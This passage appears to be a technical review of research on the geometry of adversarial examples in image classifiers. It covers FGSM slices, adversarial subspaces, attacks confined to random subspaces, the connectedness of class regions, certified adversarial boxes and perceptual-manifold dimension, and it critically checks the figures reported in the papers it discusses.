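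johnnyasd12's *Lecture 16*, a set of online notes on a lecture by Goodfellow, describes a grid of such slices for CIFAR-10 test images. The horizontal direction comes from FGSM, the vertical one is random, and white marks the correct label. The right-hand side of the slices, where the image has moved far enough along the FGSM direction, has wrong labels. When both axes are random, the label stays correct in all but one of the slices. In slides for a similar lecture, Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, comments on the random slices that "adversarial examples are not noise".

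A flat decision boundary would produce both kinds of picture. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the FGSM direction has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient. The rest of the gradient is spread over CIFAR-10's other 3,071 dimensions, so a random vertical axis typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the gradient. The boundary would then cross the slice as an almost vertical line, tilted by less than one degree, with wrong labels everywhere to its right. In a slice with two random axes, the boundary would be about 40 times as far from the centre as it is along the gradient, so it would usually fall outside the picture.

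Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* that decision boundaries near data points are flat along most directions.

The slices are evidence against thin tubes, because a tube of wrong labels would appear as a narrow horizontal streak. They are much less sensitive to a region that is thin in only a few directions, as are tests with random noise. A random vertical axis is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so on CIFAR-10 a region that is thin in one direction would typically look about 55 times as tall as it is thick.

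Drawing several slices for each image helps a little. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) pairs each adversarial direction with four random perpendicular ones. Ordinary convolutional networks had regions of wrong labels in these slices, while networks with an additional "dustbin" class assigned those regions to that class. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports a more extreme change on MNIST, where an ordinary network made confident predictions throughout the space close to a digit, but a network trained for a long time with a different kind of neuron made predictions only at the digit itself. The wide bands therefore depend on how a network extrapolates from its training images, and other designs need not have them.

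The choice of axes matters too. *Multi-attacks* (2023), a study of single changes that affect many images at once, includes a search for two directions that together produce a chosen pattern of labels. The printed slice starts from an image of an aeroplane, and the points that an ImageNet network labels "turtle" form a picture of a tortoise on a background of "daisy". Pixel space has so many dimensions that someone who optimises both axes can find very unusual slices. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's random vertical axis avoids this problem.

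### One gradient shared among many directions

A slice tests one perpendicular direction at a time. Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, instead looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular changes that each fool the network separately. They call their most successful method the gradient aligned adversarial subspace.

Write ∇J for the gradient of the loss at the original image, ε for the greatest length allowed and γ for the increase in loss that is enough to change the label. If the loss is close to linear, the task is to find perpendicular changes r₁, …, r_k such that

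‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε and rᵢ·∇J ≥ γ for every i.

A change of length ε meets the second condition if its cosine with the gradient is at least

α = γ / (ε‖∇J‖).

The paper prints this fraction upside down. As printed, α would exceed 1 whenever a step of length ε along the gradient was more than enough to fool the network, which is impossible for a cosine. The paper also states after the formula that the number of directions increases with γ and decreases with ε, when the reverse is true.

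The number of perpendicular directions with a cosine of at least α is limited. Let g be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let u₁, …, u_k be perpendicular directions, also of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's components along these directions add up to at most 1:

(g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_k)² ≤ 1.

Each term is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1 and k is at most 1/α². It also can't exceed the number of dimensions.

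One can always reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, by arranging the k directions like the edges that meet at one corner of a k-dimensional cube, with the gradient along the cube's diagonal. Each edge then has a cosine of 1/√k with the diagonal. In an ordinary cube, where k = 3, the angle between them is about 55°. If the cosine must be at least 0.15, the limit is 1/0.15² = 44.4, which allows 44 directions, each about 81° from the gradient.

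If the loss really is linear, γ/‖∇J‖ is the distance r from the image to the decision boundary, and the limit becomes

k = (ε/r)².

Doubling the allowed length of a change quadruples the number of directions. In practice, the required increase in loss, γ, is unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values, tested every change on the network itself and kept the set with the most changes that caused misclassification.

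### The counts on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues searched for directions that lead to misclassification on one network, allowing changes of length up to 5, and then tried the same changes on a second network. The table gives the average number of directions per image and the percentage of random points in the space spanned by those directions that fooled each network.

| Type of network | Directions that fooled the first network | Directions that also fooled the second | Random points that fooled the first (%) | Random points that fooled the second (%) |
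|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99 | 89 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80 | 63 |

For the most vulnerable images, more than 200 directions led to misclassification on the first fully connected network. Tramèr and colleagues give a smaller figure in their abstract, about 25 dimensions, which is the number that transferred between the two fully connected networks.

The 99% result shows that the model misclassifies nearly all points between the counted directions, but it does not show that this holds for the whole subspace they span. A subspace contains the reverse of every change in it, and if the loss is linear, reversing a change that raises the loss lowers it. At most half of all random points in the subspace could then raise the loss, and only about one in six would raise it enough to cause misclassification. The high rate makes more sense if the random points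 were blends of the counted directions with only positive weights, though the paper does not specify this. Such a blend is closer to the gradient's direction than the separate directions are, and an equal blend of all 44 follows the gradient exactly. The adversarial region would then be a broad cone around the gradient.

This would also explain why the random points transferred better than the counted directions. When there are as many directions as the limit allows, each may move the image barely past the first network's boundary. Slightly more than half of them fooled the second fully connected network, and only about 15% fooled the second convolutional one. When the method looked for just one direction per image, these rates were 94% and 69%.

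Tramèr and colleagues suggest that two networks' adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap when the subspaces have more dimensions. But two unrelated 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space would almost never share a direction, since their dimensions add up to only 88. So the overlap must come mostly from similar gradients, which is consistent with the short distances the same paper reports between different models' boundaries.

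Their other search methods show that the count depends heavily on how a search divides up the gradient. One method looked first for the most damaging change, allowing for curvature in the loss, and then for the best change perpendicular to it. It found only one direction per image. The curvature was so slight that the first change almost coincided with the gradient, and nothing perpendicular to it fooled the network. The method that found 44 directions gives each a small share of the same gradient. A single flat boundary would be enough to produce that count, so it does not mean that the network has 44 separate weaknesses.

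Another method searched only the cell around each image within which a piecewise linear network is exactly linear. On the first fully connected network, it found adversarial images for 93% of the test digits, with an average of 2.58 perpendicular directions. On the second, deeper network, it found none for any of the digits tested, although FGSM succeeded on all of them. The deeper network's nearest errors were therefore usually outside the cell, so near-linearity can explain them only if it extends across several cells.

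Tramèr and colleagues also tested networks that detect Android malware from 1,000 yes-or-no features. They divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and reversed one group at a time. On average, reversing any one of 42 groups caused the first network to misclassify the program, and 22 of these groups also caused the second network to misclassify it. Reversing ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the program unchanged. The researchers did not check whether all the altered programs would still have worked as malware.

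### How the count depends on length

A length limit of 5 is large for MNIST. It equals 0.18 per pixel, about three times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for similar networks. If the number of directions grows with the square of the limit, a limit of 2.5 would give about 11 directions instead of 44, and a limit of 1.7, close to Szegedy and colleagues' average, would give about five.

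Changes of this size can also affect what people see. Goodfellow shows three changes to an image, all with a length of 3.96. One turns it into a real example of another class, one makes it unrecognisable, and a random one leaves its class unchanged. Some of the directions that Tramèr and colleagues counted at length 5 may therefore also change which digit people see or make it unrecognisable to them.

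Even 44 directions are few compared with MNIST's 784 dimensions. According to johnnyasd12, Goodfellow interprets the number as a measure of how easily random noise produces an adversarial image. If the boundary is flat and the required cosine is 0.15, a random change of length 5 causes a misclassification about once in 75,000 attempts. For an image with 200 directions, the required cosine falls to 0.07 and the chance rises to about one in 40.

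The flat-boundary formula does not match all of the paper's measurements. The average distance to the boundary along the attack direction was 1.64 for the deeper fully connected network, which gives (5/1.64)², or only about nine directions. The 44 directions come from the shallower network, whose boundary may be closer. Using the average distance can also make the count too low, because the few images closest to the boundary contribute most of the directions. If half the images were 0.5 from the boundary and half were 2.78, the average distance would still be 1.64, but the average count would be about 52. Each of the nine wrong digits also has its own boundary, so different directions may lead to different wrong labels.

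### Attacks confined to random subspaces

Godfrey and colleagues restricted the attacker to a randomly chosen subspace and measured how often the attack still succeeded. Their practical concern was an attacker who controls only some of a system's inputs, such as one of several sensors.

The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, the researchers drew a new subspace, usually by choosing at random which pixel values could change and freezing the rest, and ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent within it. They repeated this for 32 subspace sizes and 32 limits on the size of the change for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for eight of each for ImageNet. They also had to enlarge the attack's steps, because with some standard step sizes the attack never used the full change allowed, which would have distorted the comparison.

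Success rates fell noticeably only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against the allowed change, each subspace size gave a different curve, but all the curves had the same shape. They nearly coincided once the horizontal axis showed

ε × (d/n)^(1/q),

where d is the number of dimensions the attacker controls, n is the number in the whole pixel space and ε is the limit on the change. The exponent depends on how one measures the change. For a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, q is 1, so an attacker with half of the pixel values has to change each of them twice as much. For a limit on total length, q is 2, so an attacker needs twice the length with a quarter of the dimensions. In general, 1/p + 1/q = 1, where p is the number of the norm: 2 for total length and infinity for the largest single change.

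On MNIST, Godfrey and colleagues also tried subspaces at arbitrary angles to the pixel axes, with a limit on total length. The results were similar, so the law does not depend on choosing whole pixels.

The formula holds less well when the limit applies to the sum of all absolute changes (p = 1). The best attack on a linear score then puts the entire change into the most influential pixel value, so success depends on whether the attacker happens to control a value with a very large weight. Under the formula, the number of dimensions would not matter in this case. The curves seemed to converge only for large subspaces.

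The 10% threshold depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. If the limit is on the change to each pixel value, controlling a tenth of the values is about as effective as controlling all of them with a tenth of the limit. If the limit is on the perturbation's length, controlling a tenth of the values has the same effect as dividing that limit by about 3.2. The restriction hardly reduces the attacker's success if the original limit was far more than needed, but reduces it sharply if the limit was barely enough.

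### The law in a linear model

Godfrey and colleagues derive the law from a classifier with two classes and a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b. Let w_V be the part of the weight vector that lies in the attacker's subspace. The smallest change within the subspace that brings the score to zero has size

|w·x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q.

When the limit is on the largest change to any pixel value, the relevant norm is ‖w_V‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights of the pixel values that the attacker controls. For d values chosen at random out of n, this sum averages d/n of the full sum. When the limit is on the length of the change, the relevant norm is ‖w_V‖₂, the length of w_V. Its square, the sum of the squared weights, also averages d/n of the total, so the length is about √(d/n) of the full length.

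In the earlier example, the logistic regression for 3s and 7s had weights of size 0.1, and the image scored 5. To bring that score to 0, an attacker who controls all 784 pixels has to change each by 0.064, which moves the image a distance of 1.8. An attacker who controls only a random tenth of the pixels has to change each by 0.64, and the distance rises to 5.6.

Godfrey and colleagues conclude that their results support the theory that adversarial images result from locally linear behaviour in many dimensions. This simple model predicts the results even for a deep ImageNet network, including the different exponents for the two kinds of limit. The theory of nearly flat boundaries in the 2016 paper by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard gives the same law for total length. The formula that Godfrey and colleagues take from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* is not obviously consistent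 with the measurements, but they do not call it wrong, because it comes from a series of inequalities that may be loose.

The results support only part of the linearity hypothesis. The law describes how an attack weakens as the attacker loses dimensions, whatever its initial strength. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for half-black and half-white pictures has no adversarial images, yet it follows the same law. An attacker has to change each pixel on the informative side by 0.5, or by 1 if only a random half of those pixels can be changed. The law also depends more on the shape of the boundary than on how the score changes on the way to it. A score that rises steeply and then levels off, but depends only on w·x, has flat boundaries and would give the same curves. The results are therefore good evidence that the boundaries of deep networks are nearly flat at the scale of these attacks, but they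 don't explain why the boundaries are so close to real images.

### Twenty-five directions and a random tenth

The two findings fit together if the boundary is roughly flat. Tramèr and colleagues counted directions that each succeed alone, and there are (ε/r)² of them. A random subspace with d dimensions contains none of these directions exactly, but it does contain a shadow of the gradient, with about √(d/n) of the gradient's full length. A step of length ε along this shadow reaches the boundary if ε√(d/n) is at least r, so the subspace needs about

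d = n(r/ε)²

dimensions. Multiplying the two numbers gives n. The more perpendicular directions there are around an image, the fewer random dimensions an attacker needs. The table gives both numbers for MNIST.

| Allowed length ÷ distance to boundary | Perpendicular directions that each succeed | Random dimensions an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 196 (25%) |
| 3.16 | 10 | 78 (10%) |
| 5 | 25 | 31 (4%) |
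| 6.65 | 44 | 18 (2.3%) |
| 28 | 784 | 1 (0.1%) |

An attacker could thus typically push an image with 25 successful directions across the boundary using only 31 random dimensions, well below a tenth of the total. In the last row, a single random line is typically enough, because the allowed length has reached the random distance of √n times r.

*Multi-attacks* mentions an earlier method that needs only about ten random directions to find images that a network misclassifies with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, by the same formula, the shortest change that reaches a flat boundary within a ten-dimensional subspace would be about 18 times as long as the shortest change in the full pixel space. Ten dimensions can therefore be enough when the search is free to move far from its starting point, but an attacker who has to keep the change invisible may need hundreds.

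These numbers apply to subspaces chosen without regard to the network. An attacker who knows the gradient and can choose the subspace needs only one dimension, the direction of the gradient. Godfrey and colleagues point out that most practical attacks restricted to a subspace choose it carefully, for example by changing only certain spatial frequencies, so random subspaces probably understate what such attacks can do with the same number of dimensions.

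## How much of pixel space a class covers and whether it is connected

The region that a classifier labels "cat" contains photographs of cats, adversarial images of other animals and a great many images that look like static. If adversarial images lie in isolated pockets, most of them should be disconnected from the photographs of cats. If a class's region covers much of pixel space, an image of anything else may be close to it simply because the region is so large.

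### Labels for random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on images of Gaussian noise. A classifier that has to choose one of ten digits gives every noise image some label, so only its confidence can count as a mistake. The maxout network made confident errors 98.35% of the time, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. Softmax regression made them 59.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 70.8%, and the RBF network made none.

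The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its pixel values were darker than black or brighter than white. Softmax regression's linear scores vary more when the noise is stronger, so it would probably make fewer confident errors on noise spread evenly between black and white, which has a standard deviation of only 0.29. The percentages therefore describe the space far outside the cube of possible images better than the cube.

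The networks assigned noise images to some classes far more often than to others. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its errors as 5s and none as 8s. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. It classified about half of those errors as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks.

When Goodfellow and colleagues moved these noise images one gradient step towards "truck", the network labelled every one a truck with at least 50% confidence. A class can therefore cover almost none of the noise and still lie close to all of it. The average success rate over the ten classes was 75.3%, and the lowest was 24.7%, for aeroplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but it still made errors on noise images moved by a single FGSM step.

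### Paths that keep one label

In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues tested whether a class region is connected. They took two images with the same label and checked closely spaced points on the straight line between them. If the label changed anywhere, they took the midpoint of the line. If the midpoint had a different label, they moved it by the smallest change that restored the original one. They then repeated the procedure on each half of the path.

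They ran this search on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, for 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds. The pairs were two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarial image of a different object, or a photograph and random noise altered to get the same label. The search found a path in all three cases, with about ten intermediate points on average. Three other ImageNet networks gave similar results.

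The pairs with an adversarial image are the most relevant to whether adversarial images lie in isolated pockets. An adversarial image that CaffeNet mislabels as "puma" appears to lie in the same connected region as real photographs of pumas.

On average, the paths were only 0.01% longer than straight lines. If a path has a single bend in the middle, that extra length means the midpoint is shifted sideways by 0.7% of the distance between the two images, or about half a brightness level per pixel for photographs that differ by 80 levels per pixel. The corrections are tiny adversarial changes, so the method works partly because the target class is so close to the line.

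The regions of pixel space that classes cover are connected, but they are not convex. A random point on a straight line between two random photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and random blends of more photographs kept it less often.

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, found similar results with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Of 25 pairs of images from the same class, a straight path joined 19 and a curved path joined the other six. With so few pairs, the test can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as one in nine such pairs are unconnected.

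*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input can produce only connected regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) restates the conditions as requiring that no layer be wider than the one before it, that the weight matrices have full rank, and that the activation function be continuous, strictly increasing and able to take any real value. An ordinary ReLU does not meet the requirements for the activation function. Convolutional networks usually do not meet the width requirement, because their many filters turn each image into a much longer list of numbers.

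### Straight and crooked routes to adversarial images

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths between two images along which the loss for the chosen class stays below 0.001, which means a probability of at least 99.9%. This is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. They took the image with the highest loss on the straight line between the two and adjusted it to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line.

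On GoogLeNet, one such correction was enough to join two photographs of the same class. Joining a photograph of a golf ball to an adversarial image of a revolver that the network labelled "golf ball" took further corrections on each half of the path. Vrabel and colleagues then compared the peak loss on the straight line for 5,000 pairs of each kind. The median was 1.79 between two real photographs, which corresponds to a class probability of about 17%, and 5.99 between a real photograph and an adversarial image, which corresponds to about 0.25%.

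They used this difference to detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right 93.7% of the time for Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 69.8% of the time for FGSM.

Other adversarial images can be reached in a straight line. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, 2023) started from one photograph and moved towards another of a different class. At each step they removed the part of the movement along the gradient, so the network's confidence in the original class hardly changed, and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. Starting from a goose, they reached an image that looks like a Scottish terrier but that a ResNet-50 still confidently labels "goose".

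They did this for every pairing of five photographs from different classes, on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one. Confidence in the starting class also stayed high along the straight line from the starting photograph to the final image, then fell sharply just beyond it. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like, with the goose at the centre and an arm that nearly reaches every photograph of something else.

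The two results differ because the researchers made the adversarial images differently. Balasubramanian and colleagues started from the goose image and stayed inside its region as they changed it, whereas Vrabel and colleagues altered the other photograph without considering the path back to the real examples. Near a single photograph, the same region probably contains some points that can be joined to the real examples by a straight line inside the region, and other points that cannot.

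### Why connectedness is a weak test

Vrabel and colleagues also found connecting paths in an untrained ResNet18 with random weights. A path of only four straight segments connected two inputs that the network assigned to the same class. They conjecture that in a space with enough dimensions, almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected, even before training.

Vrabel and colleagues base their argument on percolation theory, which studies when randomly chosen cells of a grid connect. On a grid in 3,072 dimensions, each cell shares a face with 6,144 others. If every cell independently gets one of ten labels at random, it has about 614 neighbours with the same label, and nearly all the cells of one label form a single connected region. They call the argument a proof sketch because the labels of neighbouring points in a real network are not independent.

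In such a grid, the slightest noise would change the label, even though each label forms a connected region. So connectedness rules out isolated pockets but doesn't show that a region is large in any other sense. The straightness of the paths is better evidence of size, because a straight line through the random grid would change label at almost every cell, whereas CaffeNet's regions contain long straight segments.

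### Filling in loops

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the test from paths to surfaces. A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does, and a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. To look for such holes, they used the path search of Fawzi and colleagues to join four images with the same label into a loop, then tried to fill the loop with a surface on which the label never changes.

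They covered the loop with four-sided patches and checked the labels on each. If a patch failed the check, they divided it into four and moved any new corner with the wrong label to a nearby point with the right one. They filled all 6,000 loops on six ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. Between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops, depending on the network, needed no subdivision. The average surface had about 4,500 patches for the network with the easiest loops and 24,000 for the one with the hardest.

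Training made a clear difference on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. On the first attempted surface, 82% of points had the right label in the trained networks and 7% in the random ones. They first had to adjust the random networks' scores, because these networks otherwise give nearly every image the same label.

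The method accepts a patch without checking points inside it once its corners have the right label and lie within half a brightness level per pixel of one another. In a control with a known hole, it correctly failed to fill loops around holes at least this large. It could miss smaller gaps, and some adversarial changes are much smaller. Ford and colleagues' change from "panda" to "indri" has a length of 0.024, which is less than a fiftieth of a brightness level per pixel.

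### Regions certified as adversarial

All these studies check labels at separate points. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) instead proved that every point in a box-shaped region of pixel space gets the wrong label. Within a box, each pixel value can vary independently between its own two limits.

They first ran an attack many times and fitted a box around the adversarial images it found. Such a box usually contains some correctly labelled images too. They then used a verifier, a program that passes the whole box through the network and, at each layer, replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. The verifier computes a lower limit on how far the wrong class's score exceeds every other score. If the limit is positive everywhere in the box, this proves that the network assigns the wrong class to every image in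 it. Otherwise, they shrank the sides of the box, keeping their total width as large as possible, and tried again.

The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset, except those that the network misclassified or the attack could not change. The second column shows the largest change the attack could make to a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Largest change | Boxes certified | Median number of images in a box |
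|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, eight layers of 200 units | 0.045 | 53 of 53 | 10^121 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 of 32 | 10^494 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 28 of 29 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 of 44 | 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 of 36 | 10^573 |

These proofs rule out isolated points for the images tested, and they do not depend on sampling. But the counts are so large mainly because the images have many pixels. In the last row, each pixel value may rise or fall by up to two brightness levels, which allows 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147. If Dimitrov and colleagues counted images with the usual 256 levels, a certified box contains as many images as can be made by varying 820 of the 3,072 values over these five levels and fixing the rest. A random image within the attack's limit would then have about a 1 in 10^1574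 chance of falling inside the box.

The true regions may be much larger. The verifier's bounds are conservative, so some of the shrinking comes from its imprecision rather than from a real boundary, and the true regions need not be boxes. Verifiers of this kind could not yet handle ImageNet networks.

Dimitrov and colleagues also showed that sampling can mislead. Using an earlier method, they built 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared MNIST digits in which, on average, 95.5% of random samples got the wrong label. They then sampled only the corner of each region nearest the original digit, with sides a tenth as long. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples got the wrong label, and in nine of them none did. Probing with noise could likewise give a stable wrong label even when part of the neighbourhood is labelled correctly.

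### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the confident region of each class has so many dimensions that every image must be close to it. For an image x with D pixel values between 0 and 1, they define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform noise, in which every pixel value between black and white is equally likely. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, return any pixel that leaves the permitted range to its limit, and stop once the probability passes 90%.

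They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the samples vary along them:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. If one direction has half the variance and thousands of others share the rest equally, the ratio is about 4.

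The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^−d. The second neighbour is at least 10% farther away in 39% of cases with 10 dimensions, and practically never with 500. The method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so its results for high-dimensional sets are lower limits.

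A standard CIFAR-10 network was 94.78% accurate on ordinary images and 0% accurate under attack. Its participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and its neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the two figures were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

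For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the 90% threshold with a minimum similarity of 0.6 between the image and a written description. At full size, the participation ratio was over 135,000 and the neighbour estimate at least 3,450. A description made of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". But photographs of cats typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", so the 0.6 threshold excludes most real examples.

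### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with closeness. It replaces the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred on a random point of the cube. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. A random image therefore has an expected squared distance of 1/6 from the ellipsoid for each of the D − d dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In the other d dimensions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. With R as the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the expected squared distance is about

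(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For CIFAR-10, the squared distance to the ellipsoid is 512 when the ellipsoid is a single point. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension and semi-axes between 6 and 30. A direct calculation of the nearest point agrees with 50, but their formula gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores the short axes.

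The formula depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. A 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1 is at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a single point. A high-dimensional set is close to everything only if it is also very wide, and the model's semi-axes are very long compared with the cube's sides, which have length 1.

Even a squared distance of 50 is large for an adversarial attack. It corresponds to a distance of 7.1, while changing every pixel value by eight brightness levels, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, moves an image a distance of 1.7. The model alone therefore does not explain the standard network's vulnerability, although the distances Salvatore and colleagues measured on such networks were much shorter than those in the model.

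### Robust networks

The hypothesis predicts that networks that are harder to fool have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. Both estimates of dimension fell as that accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150.

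The squared distance from a noise image to the sample it produced followed the same pattern, ranging from close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same two trends.

Samples from ordinary networks looked like static, but some from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network that was 71% accurate under attack, samples for horse, dog and deer resembled the animals, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network that was 43% accurate under attack produced only noise, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

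The 90% threshold is harder for robust networks to reach. They typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test photographs they label correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. The search must therefore raise a robust network's confidence well above its usual level, which by itself makes the distances longer.

### What the starting noise contributes

The high dimensions measured for ordinary networks may come mostly from the noise where the search starts. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is D with unlimited samples and about D/(1 + D/N) with N samples. If a tiny change to the noise is enough for a network to classify it as "cat" with 90% confidence, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise.

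The table compares Salvatore and colleagues' results with what a million samples of unaltered uniform noise should give. The neighbour estimates for noise come from the expected gap between the two shortest distances.

| Network | Participation ratio | For noise alone | Neighbour estimate | For noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,063 | at least 500 | about 460 |
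| ImageNet ResNet-50 | over 130,000 | 130,800 | not measured | about 3,460 |
| CLIP, full-size images | over 135,000 | 130,800 | at least 3,450 | about 3,460 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 pixels | 2,650 | 3,063 | 412 to 420 | about 460 |

Only CLIP with small images falls clearly below noise on both measures. Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit this explanation. In ordinary networks, the variances of the samples cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 (0.083) that uniform noise has in every direction. The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

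Starting from photographs instead of noise would probably give a much lower dimension for the same network, because a small change would turn each photograph into a confident "truck" and the samples would vary in about as few ways as photographs do. Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs as a check, but they report only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them. Their other checks varied the number of samples and used the random-letter description. None of these checks separates the dimension of the manifold from that of the starting noise. The noise would also explain why random letters and real descriptions give the same dimension.

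Strictly speaking, each of these manifolds has as many dimensions as pixel space. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the image, so every image in the manifold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also in it. This is also true for the most robust networks, so their participation ratio of about 250 describes how the samples are spread, not how many directions the region extends in.

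The participation ratio can fall sharply even if all the noise remains. Suppose the search adds a pattern to each CIFAR-10 noise image, and that these patterns vary equally in ten directions and have an average squared length of 50. The resulting samples have a variance of 5.08 in each of those ten directions and 0.083 in each of the other 3,062, so their participation ratio drops from 3,072 to about 335. The farther the search moves the images in shared directions, the lower the ratio. The correlation between dimension and distance may therefore arise partly from the method.

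In the experiments, training that makes a network harder to fool near photographs also makes it harder to fool near noise, and a search that starts from noise then sometimes produces a recognisable animal. For ordinary networks, the finding that a short step from almost any image reaches every class describes adversarial vulnerability but does not explain it. The dimension could explain that vulnerability only if it were measured in a way that did not depend on how far the search travels.

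### Ten classes in one cube

Salvatore and colleagues write that a manifold with 3,060 dimensions fills nearly all of image space. But dimension is not the same as volume, and the claim cannot be true of all ten classes at once. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes, so the ten manifolds do not overlap, and on average each covers at most a tenth of image space. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average is at most a thousandth.

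A region can be close to nearly every image with far less volume. For example, suppose a half-space cuts off one part in ten billion of the CIFAR-10 cube, with its boundary at right angles to the cube's diagonal. A typical random image is only about 1.8 away from this region, compared with 23 between two random images. A distance of 1.8 is close to the length of a change of eight brightness levels to every pixel value. Ten such regions could be this close to almost every image while leaving nearly the whole cube to inputs on which the network is not confident.

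One could estimate how much of pixel space each class covers by counting the uniform noise images that a network confidently assigns to it before any search begins. Goodfellow and colleagues did a similar count with Gaussian noise and found that some classes received about half of the errors and others none.

### An estimate without noise

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, measured the dimension of confident regions by a method that does not start from noise. The researchers chose a random flat subspace through a training image of another class and searched only within it for an image that the network assigned to the target class. They then looked for the smallest number of dimensions at which the search usually reached 50% confidence.

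Two flat shapes generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line almost always meets a plane but almost never meets another line. By the same reasoning, if a random subspace of dimension d* is just large enough to meet a class region, the region's dimension is about D − d*, where D is the dimension of pixel space.

An ordinary ResNet had regions with more than 3,000 dimensions for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so searching in fewer than 72 random directions was enough to reach each class. This supports the claim of high dimension without depending on the starting noise. But the search could move any distance, so the method would also give at least 3,071 dimensions for a distant half-space, since a random line through any point eventually enters it. The result therefore shows that the regions are wide as seen from the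 photographs, but it doesn't show that they are close.

Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust. They made fewer additional errors when Fort and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 0.05 to the test images, and they were more accurate on images with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as noise. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it.

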